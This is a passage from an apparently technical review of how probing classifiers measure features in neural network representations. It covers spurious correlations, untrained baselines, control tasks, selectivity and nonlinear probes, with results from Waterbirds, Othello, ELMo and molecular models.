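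Two networks with equal scores can have different representations. Suppose the bird c and the background s are each +1 or −1. Network A has an activation equal to c, while network B has one equal to s and another equal to s + c. A linear probe can recover the bird perfectly from either network, because subtracting B's first activation from its second gives c. But the probe for network B has to learn this subtraction, which may take more examples, and a probe fitted to skewed data may fail to learn it. The background can also be decoded from network B, but not necessarily from network A.

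Accuracy also doesn't measure which images a head gets wrong or how close the others are to the decision boundary. With new heads, the ordinarily trained and Group DRO networks scored about the same on Waterbirds, but they might misclassify different images. The scores support the claim that a linear head can do about equally well on either representation, which is enough for an engineer choosing a training method, but they don't show that the networks recognise birds in the same way.

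### When a linear probe misses the feature

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, propose a definition that makes clear what a low score can establish. Fix a network, a layer, a feature and a distribution of inputs. The feature is linearly represented there if weights W and an offset b exist such that

E[loss(W·h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

where h(x) is the representation of input x, y(x) is the true value of the feature, and ε is the largest acceptable error. A probe that does well on new inputs is an example of such weights. A probe that does badly shows only that one fitting procedure, with one set of examples, did not find them. And even if no such weights exist, the network may represent the feature in another form or at another layer.

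Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. Probes for whether the disc belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers, because the network represented the board relative to the current player.

Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if not, and let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = +1. This pattern is known as XOR, and no weighted sum of m and t has the correct sign in all four cases. A linear probe for colour can therefore fail even when m and t are both perfectly decodable.

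Other features form curves, such as the circle on which some language models place the days of the week. A linear probe can pick out any single day, because a straight line can cut off any one point on a circle, but it cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. In one recurrent network, positions in a sequence formed concentric shells, which no flat boundary can separate. Nonlinear codes like these could explain a low probe score, but they can't matter much in a Waterbirds network whose linear probe already scores 93%.

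Probing the wrong layer is another common reason for missing a feature. Uselis and Oh found that linear probes worked better at earlier layers, and they conclude that representations there are less sensitive to changes in the data than the one just before the head. Lee and colleagues report that in language models, linear probes for sentiment, political perspective and truthfulness tend to work best in the middle layers. They list the reason as an open problem, since existing theory predicts linear structure at the last layer.

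Chew and Wang dispute the use of last-layer retraining on similar grounds. They argue that the averaging step before the head mixes the two features. Using small networks trained from random weights, they compared an ordinary new head with one that also learned which locations to weight. They tested both on groups where the correlation fails. Learning which locations to weight raised accuracy from 75.6% to 79.0% on their version of Dominoes. Across six data sets, the gains ranged from 1.2 to 4.0 points.

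In one of their controls, adding a hidden layer to the new head, which makes it nonlinear, increased the object's share of the influence on the output by only 1.4 percentage points, whereas learning to weight locations increased it by 13.6 points. The main obstacle was therefore the averaging over locations, not the restriction to a linear head. In another control, on coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, weighting locations gave no clear benefit. So their objection applies where the two features are at least partly in different places, as in Waterbirds, where the gain was 1.3 points.

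A feature can also be linearly decodable at the right layer but too faint for a penalised probe to recover. If network B's second activation is instead s + a·c, with a = 0.1, the bird contributes a tenth as much as the background. Subtracting the first activation from the second and multiplying by ten still recovers the bird perfectly, but this requires large weights, which the L1 penalty discourages.

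With n balanced images, the fit leaves every weight at zero if

C · n · a / 2 ≤ 1

The left side is how fast the error term falls as the second activation's weight rises from zero, and the right side is how fast the penalty rises. With 532 images and a = 0.1, the condition holds for any C below about 0.038. The two strongest of the seven penalties that Kirichenko and colleagues tried would then produce a head that guesses without using any of the activations. If a were 0.003, even the weakest penalty would produce such a head.

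Standardising solves this problem when an activation encodes only the faint feature, because it scales that activation up. It doesn't help here, because the background accounts for almost all the variation in the second activation. Choosing C by accuracy on other images does help, as long as at least one of the values tried makes the regularisation weak enough.

### How finely the concept is specified

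A network can also keep part of a core feature and lose the rest. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, trained networks on pictures that combine a handwritten digit with a photograph of an automobile, truck, cat or dog, and used the object in the photograph as the label. In training, the digit 1 appeared only with automobiles and cats, while trucks and dogs appeared with a different digit. The digit therefore narrowed the label to two classes, and the network needed the photograph only to tell a vehicle from an animal.

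In the test images, every digit appeared with every object. When the digit was a 1, the network predicted "automobile" or "cat" 99.7% of the time, and it classified 99% of the dogs as cats. Du then retrained the last layer on data without the link between digit and object. As a baseline, he used a network trained on photographs without digits. Accuracies are in percent:

| | Exact class | Vehicle or animal |
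|---|---|---|
| Original head | 49.24 | 96.83 |
| New head | 68.12 | 97.55 |
| Baseline network | 87.75 | 98.30 |

Whether this network had learned the core feature depends on which feature we count as core. If it is the difference between vehicles and animals, the original network had learned it almost as well as the baseline and was using it. If it is the exact class, the original network's predictions were no better than one could make from the digit and the broad category alone, and a new last layer recovered only part of the shortfall.

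Dividing the first column by the second gives the accuracy on the finer distinction among images whose broad category the model got right. This was 51% with the original head, about the same as guessing between two classes, and 70% with the new head. The baseline reached 89%, so the new head closed about half of the gap between guessing and the baseline.

Du suggests that intermediate layers may lose information about the exact class when the spurious feature is perfectly correlated with the label. Retraining the last layer can't confirm this, because the scores could be the same if the information were still present but a linear head couldn't read it. In either case, the network could already separate cats from dogs by the digit, so training did little to make it learn how the animals differ.

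Lee and colleagues propose a definition that deals with this by requiring a precise feature and an error tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, the new head shows that "vehicle or animal" is linearly represented in Du's network, but not that the four exact classes are. Tests on the Othello network also gave opposite results for two descriptions of the same discs, although the cause there was how the information was encoded, not a loss of detail. The 92.9% on Waterbirds likewise applies to a choice between two broad classes, and is no evidence that the representation separates one species of gull from another.

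## When a linear probe succeeds although training did not teach the feature

A linear probe can score well on new, balanced images even if the training run under study contributed nothing to the score. The information may have passed through random weights or come from an earlier training run, and sometimes the probe is using a different feature. To check, one can run the same probe in a setting where the training run cannot explain its success and compare the two scores.

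### Untrained networks

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, fitted linear probes to untrained networks with random weights. Each image in one of their data sets shows a large letter (the shape) made of small copies of a different letter (the texture), such as an H built from Es. In an untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional image network, probes on the last convolutional layer identified each letter with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. In an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25%.

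Another data set shows single objects that vary in shape, texture and colour. Probes recovered colour perfectly from untrained networks of both architectures, and they did better on shape than on texture. A perfect score for colour in a trained network would therefore be no evidence that training contributed to it.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained the networks to classify images by one feature and repeated the measurement. They call a feature enhanced if training makes it easier to decode, and suppressed if training makes it harder. Training enhanced the feature that defined the label, except where the probe's score was already perfect. It partly suppressed the other features, though probes still recovered them above chance.

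Training sometimes suppressed features that predicted the label perfectly. In one experiment, shape and colour each determined the label, so a network could use either. After training, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, but shape was harder to decode than before training at two of the three layers probed. Shape also became harder to decode from ResNet-50. When shape and texture each determined the label, texture became harder to decode from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. In each pair, the feature that was easier to decode before training was also easier to decode afterward.

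Kirichenko and colleagues present their results as contradicting Hermann and Lampinen's, because their probes recovered core features well from networks that relied heavily on spurious ones. The disagreement comes partly from the choice of baseline. Kirichenko and colleagues compared their networks with one trained on the core feature alone, whereas Hermann and Lampinen compared each network with itself before training. The same probe accuracy can be high relative to one baseline and low relative to the other.

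The strength of the correlation matters too. Hermann and Lampinen found that when one feature determined the label and another matched the label in at most 90% of images, training always enhanced the first. Most of Kirichenko and colleagues' best scores also come from data in which the spurious feature sometimes failed to match the label.

In a further experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave small networks 32-bit strings with two features that each predicted the label imperfectly. A linear rule could read the easy feature directly from the input, while the hard feature was an XOR of two bits and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time. Probes recovered the hard feature reliably only from networks that used it, and adding a hidden layer to the probe helped little. Probes could still decode single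 input bits with around 80% accuracy, so the networks had partly retained the bits but lost most of the information about their XOR.

Before training, when the network's weights were random, probes scored about 75% on the easy feature and no better than guessing (50%) on the hard one. A high score on the hard feature after training would therefore have been good evidence of learning, but the first 25 points above guessing on the easy feature would not.

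### Why random weights can be enough

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain results like these with a theorem about random features. Suppose that a property z of the input x is a weighted average of all the activations that random weights could produce:

z(x) = E[β(ω) · ψ(x, ω)]

Here ω is one random draw of weights, ψ(x, ω) is the resulting activation, and β(ω) is its weight in the average. An untrained layer with d units contains d such draws. A probe that weights each unit in proportion to its β computes the same average over a sample of draws instead of over all of them. As with any sample average, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. The error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

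d ≥ K²R² / (εδ)

where K is an upper limit on the size of an activation and R² is an upper limit on the average of β². To recover k properties at once, multiply the right-hand side by k.

R reflects how hard it is to build the property from random features. With K = 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, a property with R = 1 needs 400 units, while one with R = 10 needs 40,000. Given enough units, any property of this kind can be linearly decoded from an untrained network.

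The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and a probe trained on a few hundred examples may not find them. The theorem also matters little when R is very large. Whether a photograph shows a gull or a sparrow depends on the pixels in a complicated way, so 2,048 random features would probably be far too few. The objection applies more to claims that a network has learned colour or position.

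Kutluozen and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with two hidden coordinates. They passed the coordinates through 256 fixed random cosine waves and fed the result to small networks. They left some networks with random weights and trained others to output the coordinates. Once the networks were about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained.

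They propose three additional measurements to tell such networks apart. One is reverse predictivity, which is the share of the activations' total variance that can be predicted linearly from the properties, the reverse of what a probe does. Suppose that two properties each have an activation of their own, and that 98 other activations vary just as much for unrelated reasons. A probe would recover both properties perfectly, but the properties would explain only 2% of the variance.

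In the simulation, at a width of 1,024 units, this share was about 20% for untrained networks, 78% for trained ones, and 99% for those trained with a strong penalty on large weights. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps because reading a property from a faint direction requires large weights, so training under the penalty favours strong encodings.

Spectral concentration is the average share of the r largest principal components that r properties explain linearly. Principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most. Trained networks scored close to 1 at every width, while the scores of untrained networks rose from 0.16 at 4 units to 0.71 at 1,024, so this measure separates the two less clearly in wide networks.

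The remaining measurement is transfer, meaning whether a probe fitted under one set of conditions still works under another. It should if the network encodes the property in the same way in both. In the simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues fitted probes to points near the centre of the coordinate square and tested them on points further out. Probes on untrained networks did worse than those on trained ones, but came close at the largest widths.

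They then applied the same analysis to DINOv3, a 2025 image network trained on unlabelled images. The test pictures are drawings of four people and two animals in one of two styles, an underwater scene or a Western. Probes on the trained network explained 88% of the variance in the figures' positions, while probes on an untrained copy explained 33%.

But both probes used the same fixed penalty on large weights, which puts the untrained copy at a disadvantage because its activations vary less. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained copy reached 66%. An untrained baseline can therefore look much too weak if the probe's settings don't suit it.

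Reverse predictivity was 18% for the trained network and 2% for the untrained one. Even 18% is fairly low, but 100% was impossible because twelve positions cannot explain more variance than the twelve largest components contain. For the underwater pictures, this maximum was 61%. The trained network reached 35% of that maximum and the untrained one 5%.

For a probe fitted in one style and tested in the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one. Training clearly added something that random features lack, but the positions were far from dominating the representation.

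Probe scores and reverse predictivity can rank networks differently. On two standard image sets of simple shapes and objects, probes did better on a pretrained network than on an untrained one, but reverse predictivity was higher for the untrained one. The untrained network's activations varied in only a few directions, so a few properties could easily explain much of the variance. Among three sizes of DINOv3, the largest gave the best probe scores and the lowest reverse predictivity.

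Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a property encoded along a curve also scores low, even if the network encodes it faithfully. Some language models, for example, place the days of the week on a circle. Properties encoded in faint directions score low too. A low score therefore shows only that the property does not dominate the representation linearly.

Core features usually can't be expected to have high reverse predictivity. The type of bird is one of many things that vary between photographs, and a single property can never explain more of the variance than the largest component contains. A network could therefore recognise every bird and still have low reverse predictivity. A more direct way to test whether training taught the network about birds is to compare its probe results with those of a well-tuned probe on an untrained copy.

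### Features from another task

An untrained baseline can't detect features that a network learned for some other purpose. Kirichenko and colleagues checked for these on Dominoes by training networks on the top digit alone and then fitting a new head to classify the picture in the bottom half, which is the core feature. The comparison is with networks trained on whole images in which the top digit matched the label every time:

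| Bottom half | Trained on top digit only | Trained on whole images |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | about the same |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | about the same |

Features that tell a 0 from a 1 were enough for the baseline to score around 92% on coats and dresses, so the same score from the network trained on whole images isn't evidence that it learned to recognise clothing despite the shortcut. Only the results for 7s and 9s suggest that training on whole images taught the network something about the bottom half that it didn't need for the task.

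When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of images, whole-image training beat the baseline for all three kinds of picture. Learning the core feature helped the network classify the few images where the digit and label did not match. Some of the baseline's 92.1% may have been available from random weights before the network saw any digits, and the baseline does not separate that part from the effect of training on digits.

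Pretraining raises the same problem on a larger scale. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted new heads to ResNet-50 networks with different histories and measured accuracy on the worst group:

| Training before the new head | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The data set only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the data set | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The 88.7% is close to the 88.2% that Izmailov and colleagues measured in the same way. On Waterbirds, ImageNet features alone account for 38.7 of the 42.9 percentage points by which the final network beats guessing.

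ImageNet and the training images can supply some of the same information, so we can't simply attribute 90% of the Waterbirds gain to ImageNet and the rest to the Waterbirds images. On CelebA, ImageNet alone gives 23.1 points above guessing and the faces alone give 35.0. These add up to 58.1 points, but both together give only 38.3.

Training on each data set added 4.2 points to the pretrained network's score on Waterbirds and 15.2 points on CelebA. Conditional probing makes a similar comparison, measuring in bits how much information one representation adds to another. The Waterbirds gain is too large to be noise, since repeated runs varied by less than half a point, but some of it may come from the network adjusting to pasted images rather than recognizing birds better.

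Training on Waterbirds may add even less to what more recent networks have already learned. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (June 2026), Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues tried to use the data set to test a method for removing spurious correlations from probes. Their measure depended on the gap between a probe fitted to the skewed training images and a probe fitted to balanced ones. With features from three pretrained networks (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP), the probe fitted to skewed images did not seem to pick up the spurious correlation. This made the measure too noisy to use, so they dropped it.

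This is a passing remark without numbers or an explanation, so it is weak evidence, though it fits with the 94% that ConvNext Large reached before any training on Waterbirds. The remark is about frozen networks with new probes, so networks fully trained on the skewed images might still come to rely on the background.

### Cues that balancing leaves in place

All the baselines so far change the network. A false positive can also come from the probing data, if the probe predicts the label from something else that correlates with the core feature.

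Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use a feature other than the intended one even when it doesn't need to. Their result applies to probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution when a linear rule can classify all the examples correctly. They assume that the representation keeps the two features in separate activations, and that the intended feature alone is enough to classify every example. The probe will still use the other feature if that feature also predicts the label among the examples nearest the boundary.

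An invented example shows why. Suppose one activation, c, encodes the type of bird and another, s, encodes the background, and both are positive for water and negative for land. The birds that are hard to classify have c = ±1 and appear on matching backgrounds, so s equals c. The easy birds have c = ±3 and appear on the opposite backgrounds, so s is −1 when c is 3, and 1 when c is −3.

A probe that uses only the bird feature, c, classifies every image correctly, and the nearest images are at distance 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights c and the background feature, s, equally also classifies every image correctly, but its nearest images are at distance √2 (about 1.4). Maximising the margin therefore gives the background as much weight as the bird. This can happen even when the four groups are the same size. The proof does not directly cover probes fitted with an L1 penalty, which changes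 what the fit optimises.

A probe can also score fairly well from correlated features when the intended one is gone. Kumar and colleagues trained networks to hide a concept from a probe, and the probe's accuracy levelled off above 50%, at a value that tracked how often the concept and the task label agreed in the data. A probe can reach that value by using only the correlated feature, so the baseline for any probe fitted and tested on skewed data is the rate of agreement rather than 50%.

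For a known cue, they suggest comparing the probe with a clean one, fitted to examples in which the cue never varies. On Waterbirds, this could mean fitting a bird probe only to birds on land. Their spuriousness score is

|1 − A / A*|

where A is the ordinary probe's accuracy on the groups that break the correlation, and A* is the clean probe's accuracy on the same groups. If these were 60% and 90%, the score would be 0.33. A score of 0 means that the ordinary probe does as well there as the clean one.

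The same weakness affects deletion experiments like those of Elazar and colleagues, which use probes to find the directions to delete. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples in which a concept never varied, so using it could not have helped the classifiers label those examples. Deleting the concept should therefore have made almost no difference. On MultiNLI, where the concept was the presence of negation words, repeated deletion reduced accuracy to chance at every level of correlation they tried except zero. An experimenter who did not know how the classifiers had been trained would have concluded that they relied on negation.

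None of these checks works for a cue that nobody has labelled. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, estimated how much such cues contribute to ordinary probes on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. For a concept such as "horse", the procedure was:

1. Fit a linear probe to 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it mistakes for horses.
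3. Fit a new probe to separate these mistakes from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both probes on 100 images with horses and 100 without.

The new probe was trained without any examples of horses. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way averaged 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The weights of the two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions). The similarity between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in similar scenes, was only 0.44. Visualisations suggested that the ordinary probe for "car" responded partly to roads and vegetation.

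The 74% figure probably overstates the role of scenery. The new probe was trained on the ordinary probe's mistakes, and the ordinary probe had been trained on images of horses. If some of those mistakes were cows classified as horses, the new probe could learn features of four-legged animals, which are part of what makes a horse recognisable. Both probes also used the same ordinary images as negative examples, which would make their weights more alike.

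The ordinary probes also seem to have captured something of their concepts. Moving activations in the direction of the "dog" probe raised the network's predicted probability for dog breeds about 70% of the time, against roughly 50% for most other classes. Still, 81% accuracy on a set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples is weak evidence for a concept unless the two groups also have similar scenery.

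Medical images show how hard it can be to build a balanced set at all. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions. In the training images, 46% of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant cases did. To fill the missing group, Le and colleagues pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions. They had 60 validation images per group for the new head. Accuracies are in percent:

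| Group | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The original network did worst on malignant lesions without a patch, and a new head improved accuracy on that group by 21 points, a gain that resembles the Waterbirds result. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by almost 17 points, making them the new worst group. Averaged over the two groups without patches, accuracy rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The new head therefore improved on malignant lesions mostly by answering "malignant" more often, and only slightly by distinguishing better between lesions. The training set had more than seven benign images for every malignant one, so we would expect a head fitted to equal numbers of each to answer "malignant" more often.

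Le and colleagues also looked at which parts of the image activated individual neurons. The new head gave zero weight to 96% of the neurons. Some of those it kept responded only to the lesion, but others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. Le and colleagues caution that such activation maps may be inaccurate and that results on one data set may not generalise.

The accuracies also suggest that patches still affected classification. With the new head, accuracy was 18 points higher for benign lesions and 13 points higher for malignant ones when a patch was present. The new head may have been able to tell real patches from pasted ones. That would reveal the label, because every real patch in the balanced set is next to a benign lesion and every pasted patch is next to a malignant one. The original network may also have treated them differently. It classified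 every benign lesion with a real patch correctly, but a pasted patch did not make it any more likely to call a malignant lesion benign. Photographs of malignant lesions with real patches would test this explanation, but the data set has none.

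## Nonlinear probes

A linear probe can fail on a feature that the representation encodes perfectly, such as the colour of a disc in the Othello network, which depends on the product of m (whether the disc belongs to the current player) and t (whose turn it is). The usual remedy is to give the probe a hidden layer, which makes it a small multilayer perceptron (MLP). With one hidden layer, it computes

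f(h) = v · max(0, Wh + b) + c

where h is the representation. Each row of W defines a hidden unit, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and replaces negative results with zero. The probe then takes a weighted sum of the hidden units.

Two hidden units are enough for the Othello disc. One computes max(0, m + t) and the other computes max(0, −m − t). Since m and t are each ±1, the outputs sum to 2 when m and t agree and to 0 when they differ, so subtracting 1 gives m × t. Nonlinear probes have also helped on real language data. Lee and colleagues cite one that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

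The Othello example also shows why success is harder to interpret with a nonlinear probe. The probe did the multiplication itself, so its perfect score is no evidence that the network worked out the disc's colour. A larger probe can compute much more by itself. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) compares linear probes with MLP probes of 128 hidden units on networks that process sequences of measurements. For properties such as volatility, the MLP probes already reached their best scores at the first layer, which only re-encodes the raw measurements. The paper attributes this to the probes' ability to undo the encoding and calculate the volatility themselves. Linear probes improved at later layers, where the network had put the information into a form they could read.

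### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They built the control task as follows:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely.
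2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same kind on these labels and test it on other sentences.

If "dog" happens to draw the tag for past-tense verbs, every "dog" is a past-tense verb in the control task. Grammar is no help here, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. It can do no better than chance on words that did not occur in its training data. The measure is

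selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are the results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in percent:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

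A hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. Shrinking the layer to 10 units removed much of the probe's capacity to memorise, with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it left selectivity at about 4.

A high control score shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task. The larger probe's errors give some indirect evidence of what it was doing. It often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it combined separate signs that a word was a name and that it was plural, which the linear probe was less able to do.

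Nonlinear probes did achieve higher accuracy on a harder task, identifying the word that each word grammatically depends on. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned each probe for selectivity, an MLP reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the nearest equivalent of a linear probe. But the MLP's selectivity was only 3.0, compared with 7.9 for the other probe, so part of the gain could still come from the probe itself.

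Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help the probe with both tasks.

Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) confirmed this with the language model GPT-2. An MLP probe scored 69.6% on a control task with the trained network and 45.7% with a randomly initialised copy. If the control measured only the probe's capacity, the two scores should have been about the same.

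Selectivity can be negative even for a property that the network encodes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two measures of a word's place in the grammatical structure. This happened because word identity was easier to read than the true labels. When no test word appears in the training data, the control probe cannot succeed, so selectivity does not measure memorisation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues on these grounds that control tasks do not apply to its own experiments on counting letters in words.

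A control for a core feature has to match the shortcut the probe might take. If we gave each bird species in Waterbirds a random label, a probe could learn those labels only by recognising species, so a high control score would be partly a sign that the network represents birds well.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that would suit Waterbirds better. Its probes separate successful from failed hidden states in chains of reasoning, and the success rate varies with position in the chain. For the control, the experimenters shuffled the labels among states at the same position, so a probe could learn only from position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one language model and 0.26 in another. AUROC is the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative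 one, and guessing gives 0.5. With skewed Waterbirds images, one could likewise shuffle the bird labels among images that share a background type, to see how well a probe does from the background alone.

### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that there is "no difference" between a probe learning the task and the representation encoding the answer, a distinction that control tasks rely on. For them, the purpose of probing is to measure how much information a representation contains about a property, regardless of how hard that information is to extract. Any probe can only underestimate this amount, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

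The argument is valid if one accepts that definition of the purpose, but it also implies that no network's vectors can contain more information about grammar than the sentence itself, since processing cannot add information. BERT's vectors already contain exactly as much if they differ for every sentence, as they almost certainly do, because an unlimited probe could then work out the sentence and do the whole task from there. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that probing may not be well founded in this sense, and that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

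The same holds for images, so this measure wouldn't help someone decide whether a bird classifier needs a new head or a new representation.

In *Pareto Probing* (2020), a partly overlapping group, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, replied that neither accuracy nor simplicity alone is the right target. If only the simplest probes count, the best representation is often a one-hot code, which gives every word its own coordinate regardless of the sentence it appears in. Under one measure of complexity, based on the size of a linear probe's weights, one-hot codes and simple word vectors both beat BERT at every level of complexity at predicting part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so looking up each word in a dictionary gives the right answer 86% of the time in English.

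They therefore report the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. For each representation, they trained 50 probes with between zero and five hidden layers. To measure a probe's complexity, they trained the same architecture on shuffled labels and recorded how many of these labels it could memorise. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they shuffled the labels of individual occurrences rather than of whole words, and measured accuracy on the training data. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes form a frontier, and the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises how accurate probes of the representation can be across levels of complexity.

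BERT still had little or no advantage on part of speech. But on full dependency parsing, which requires the grammatical structure of the whole sentence, its hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for simple word vectors and 0.32 for one-hot codes. Whether the probes showed a difference between the representations therefore depended heavily on the task.

A frontier of probe accuracy against complexity can make the choice of probe irrelevant. If a network trained with a shortcut gives lower accuracy at every level of complexity than one trained without it, the shortcut made the core feature harder to recover. If the frontiers cross, the answer depends on how much complexity one allows. It also depends on how one measures complexity, which Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues call a very open problem.

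### An XOR feature that nonlinear probes could not recover

The 32-bit strings of Hermann and Lampinen, whose networks could prefer an easy feature to a more reliable XOR, also provide a test of nonlinear probes. The experimenters built each string in three steps:

1. Choose a label, 0 or 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Copy the label, flip the copy 10% of the time, and draw 16 random bits whose first two have an XOR equal to the copy (XOR is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match). This is the hard feature, which agrees with the label 90% of the time.
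3. Do the same for another 16 bits with an easy feature, which a single linear layer can read. Its reliability varies between experiments from 50%, which is useless, to 100%.

The network had four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and it trained on 256 examples. To find out which feature it used, Hermann and Lampinen tested it on data in which only one of the two features still predicted the label. They then probed the last hidden layer.

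The network used the XOR when the easy feature was unreliable, and switched to the easy feature as that feature became more reliable. Linear probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but they could read the XOR only when the network used it.

Hermann and Lampinen repeated the test using a probe with 64 hidden units, trained on 2,048 examples, four times as many as before. It did slightly better than a linear probe trained on the same examples, mostly when the easy feature was moderately reliable. But its accuracy on the XOR still fell sharply as the network came to rely on the easy feature.

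Computing an XOR takes only two hidden units when both bits are clean, so the probe was large enough. Noise in the bits is a more likely obstacle, since linear probes read single bits from the unused half of the string with only about 80% accuracy. If a probe reads both relevant bits that well, with independent errors, the XOR of its two readings is right when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

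A probe that computes the XOR of two bits by first reading each bit will be inaccurate even if each bit is fairly easy to read. To get the XOR right 90% of the time, it would have to read each bit correctly about 95% of the time.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, a 2024 follow-up to this work, raises the possibility that a network strongly represents the components of a hard feature without representing the feature itself. It notes that there are several ways to build an XOR. A network can compute "at least one bit is 1" and "both bits are 1", and a linear probe then gets the XOR by subtracting the second from the first. Or it can compute "only the first bit is 1" and "only the second bit is 1", and the probe then adds them. Since even nonlinear probes did badly, the network that relied on the easy feature probably kept neither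 pair in readable form.

Whether the XOR was missing depends on the probe's limits. The network's hidden units never turn two different sums into the same output, so unless the weights line up in a very unlikely way, different strings still produce different activations. An unlimited probe could then identify the string and compute the XOR perfectly. The experiment shows only that a 64-unit probe could not do so with 2,048 examples. For anyone hoping to repair the network with a new linear head, the XOR is effectively missing. A single score does not show how quickly the probe would improve with more examples.

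### A property that survives linear removal

A low linear score can mislead an experimenter who has tried to delete a property and wants to know whether it is gone. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) studied networks that predict the properties of molecules. He wanted to know how much they represent about a molecule's geometry (how its atoms are arranged) apart from its composition (which atoms it contains). He described composition with six numbers: the shares of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, and the number of atoms. He then used linear regression to predict every activation from these numbers and kept only the residual, the part the regression could not predict.

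As a check, he probed the residuals for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. The scores are R², the share of the variance that a probe predicts, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average:

| Network | Linear probe | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| MACE, pretrained | −0.003 | 0.95 |
| ANI-2x | −0.002 | 0.93 |
| ViSNet | −0.003 | 0.89 |
| SchNet | −0.003 | 0.85 |
| MACE, trained on small molecules | −0.003 | 0.71 |
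| DimeNet++ | −0.003 | 0.68 |

Boosted trees sum the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which splits the data by thresholds on the activations. They succeeded because linear regression removes only the linear part of the relation between composition and activations.

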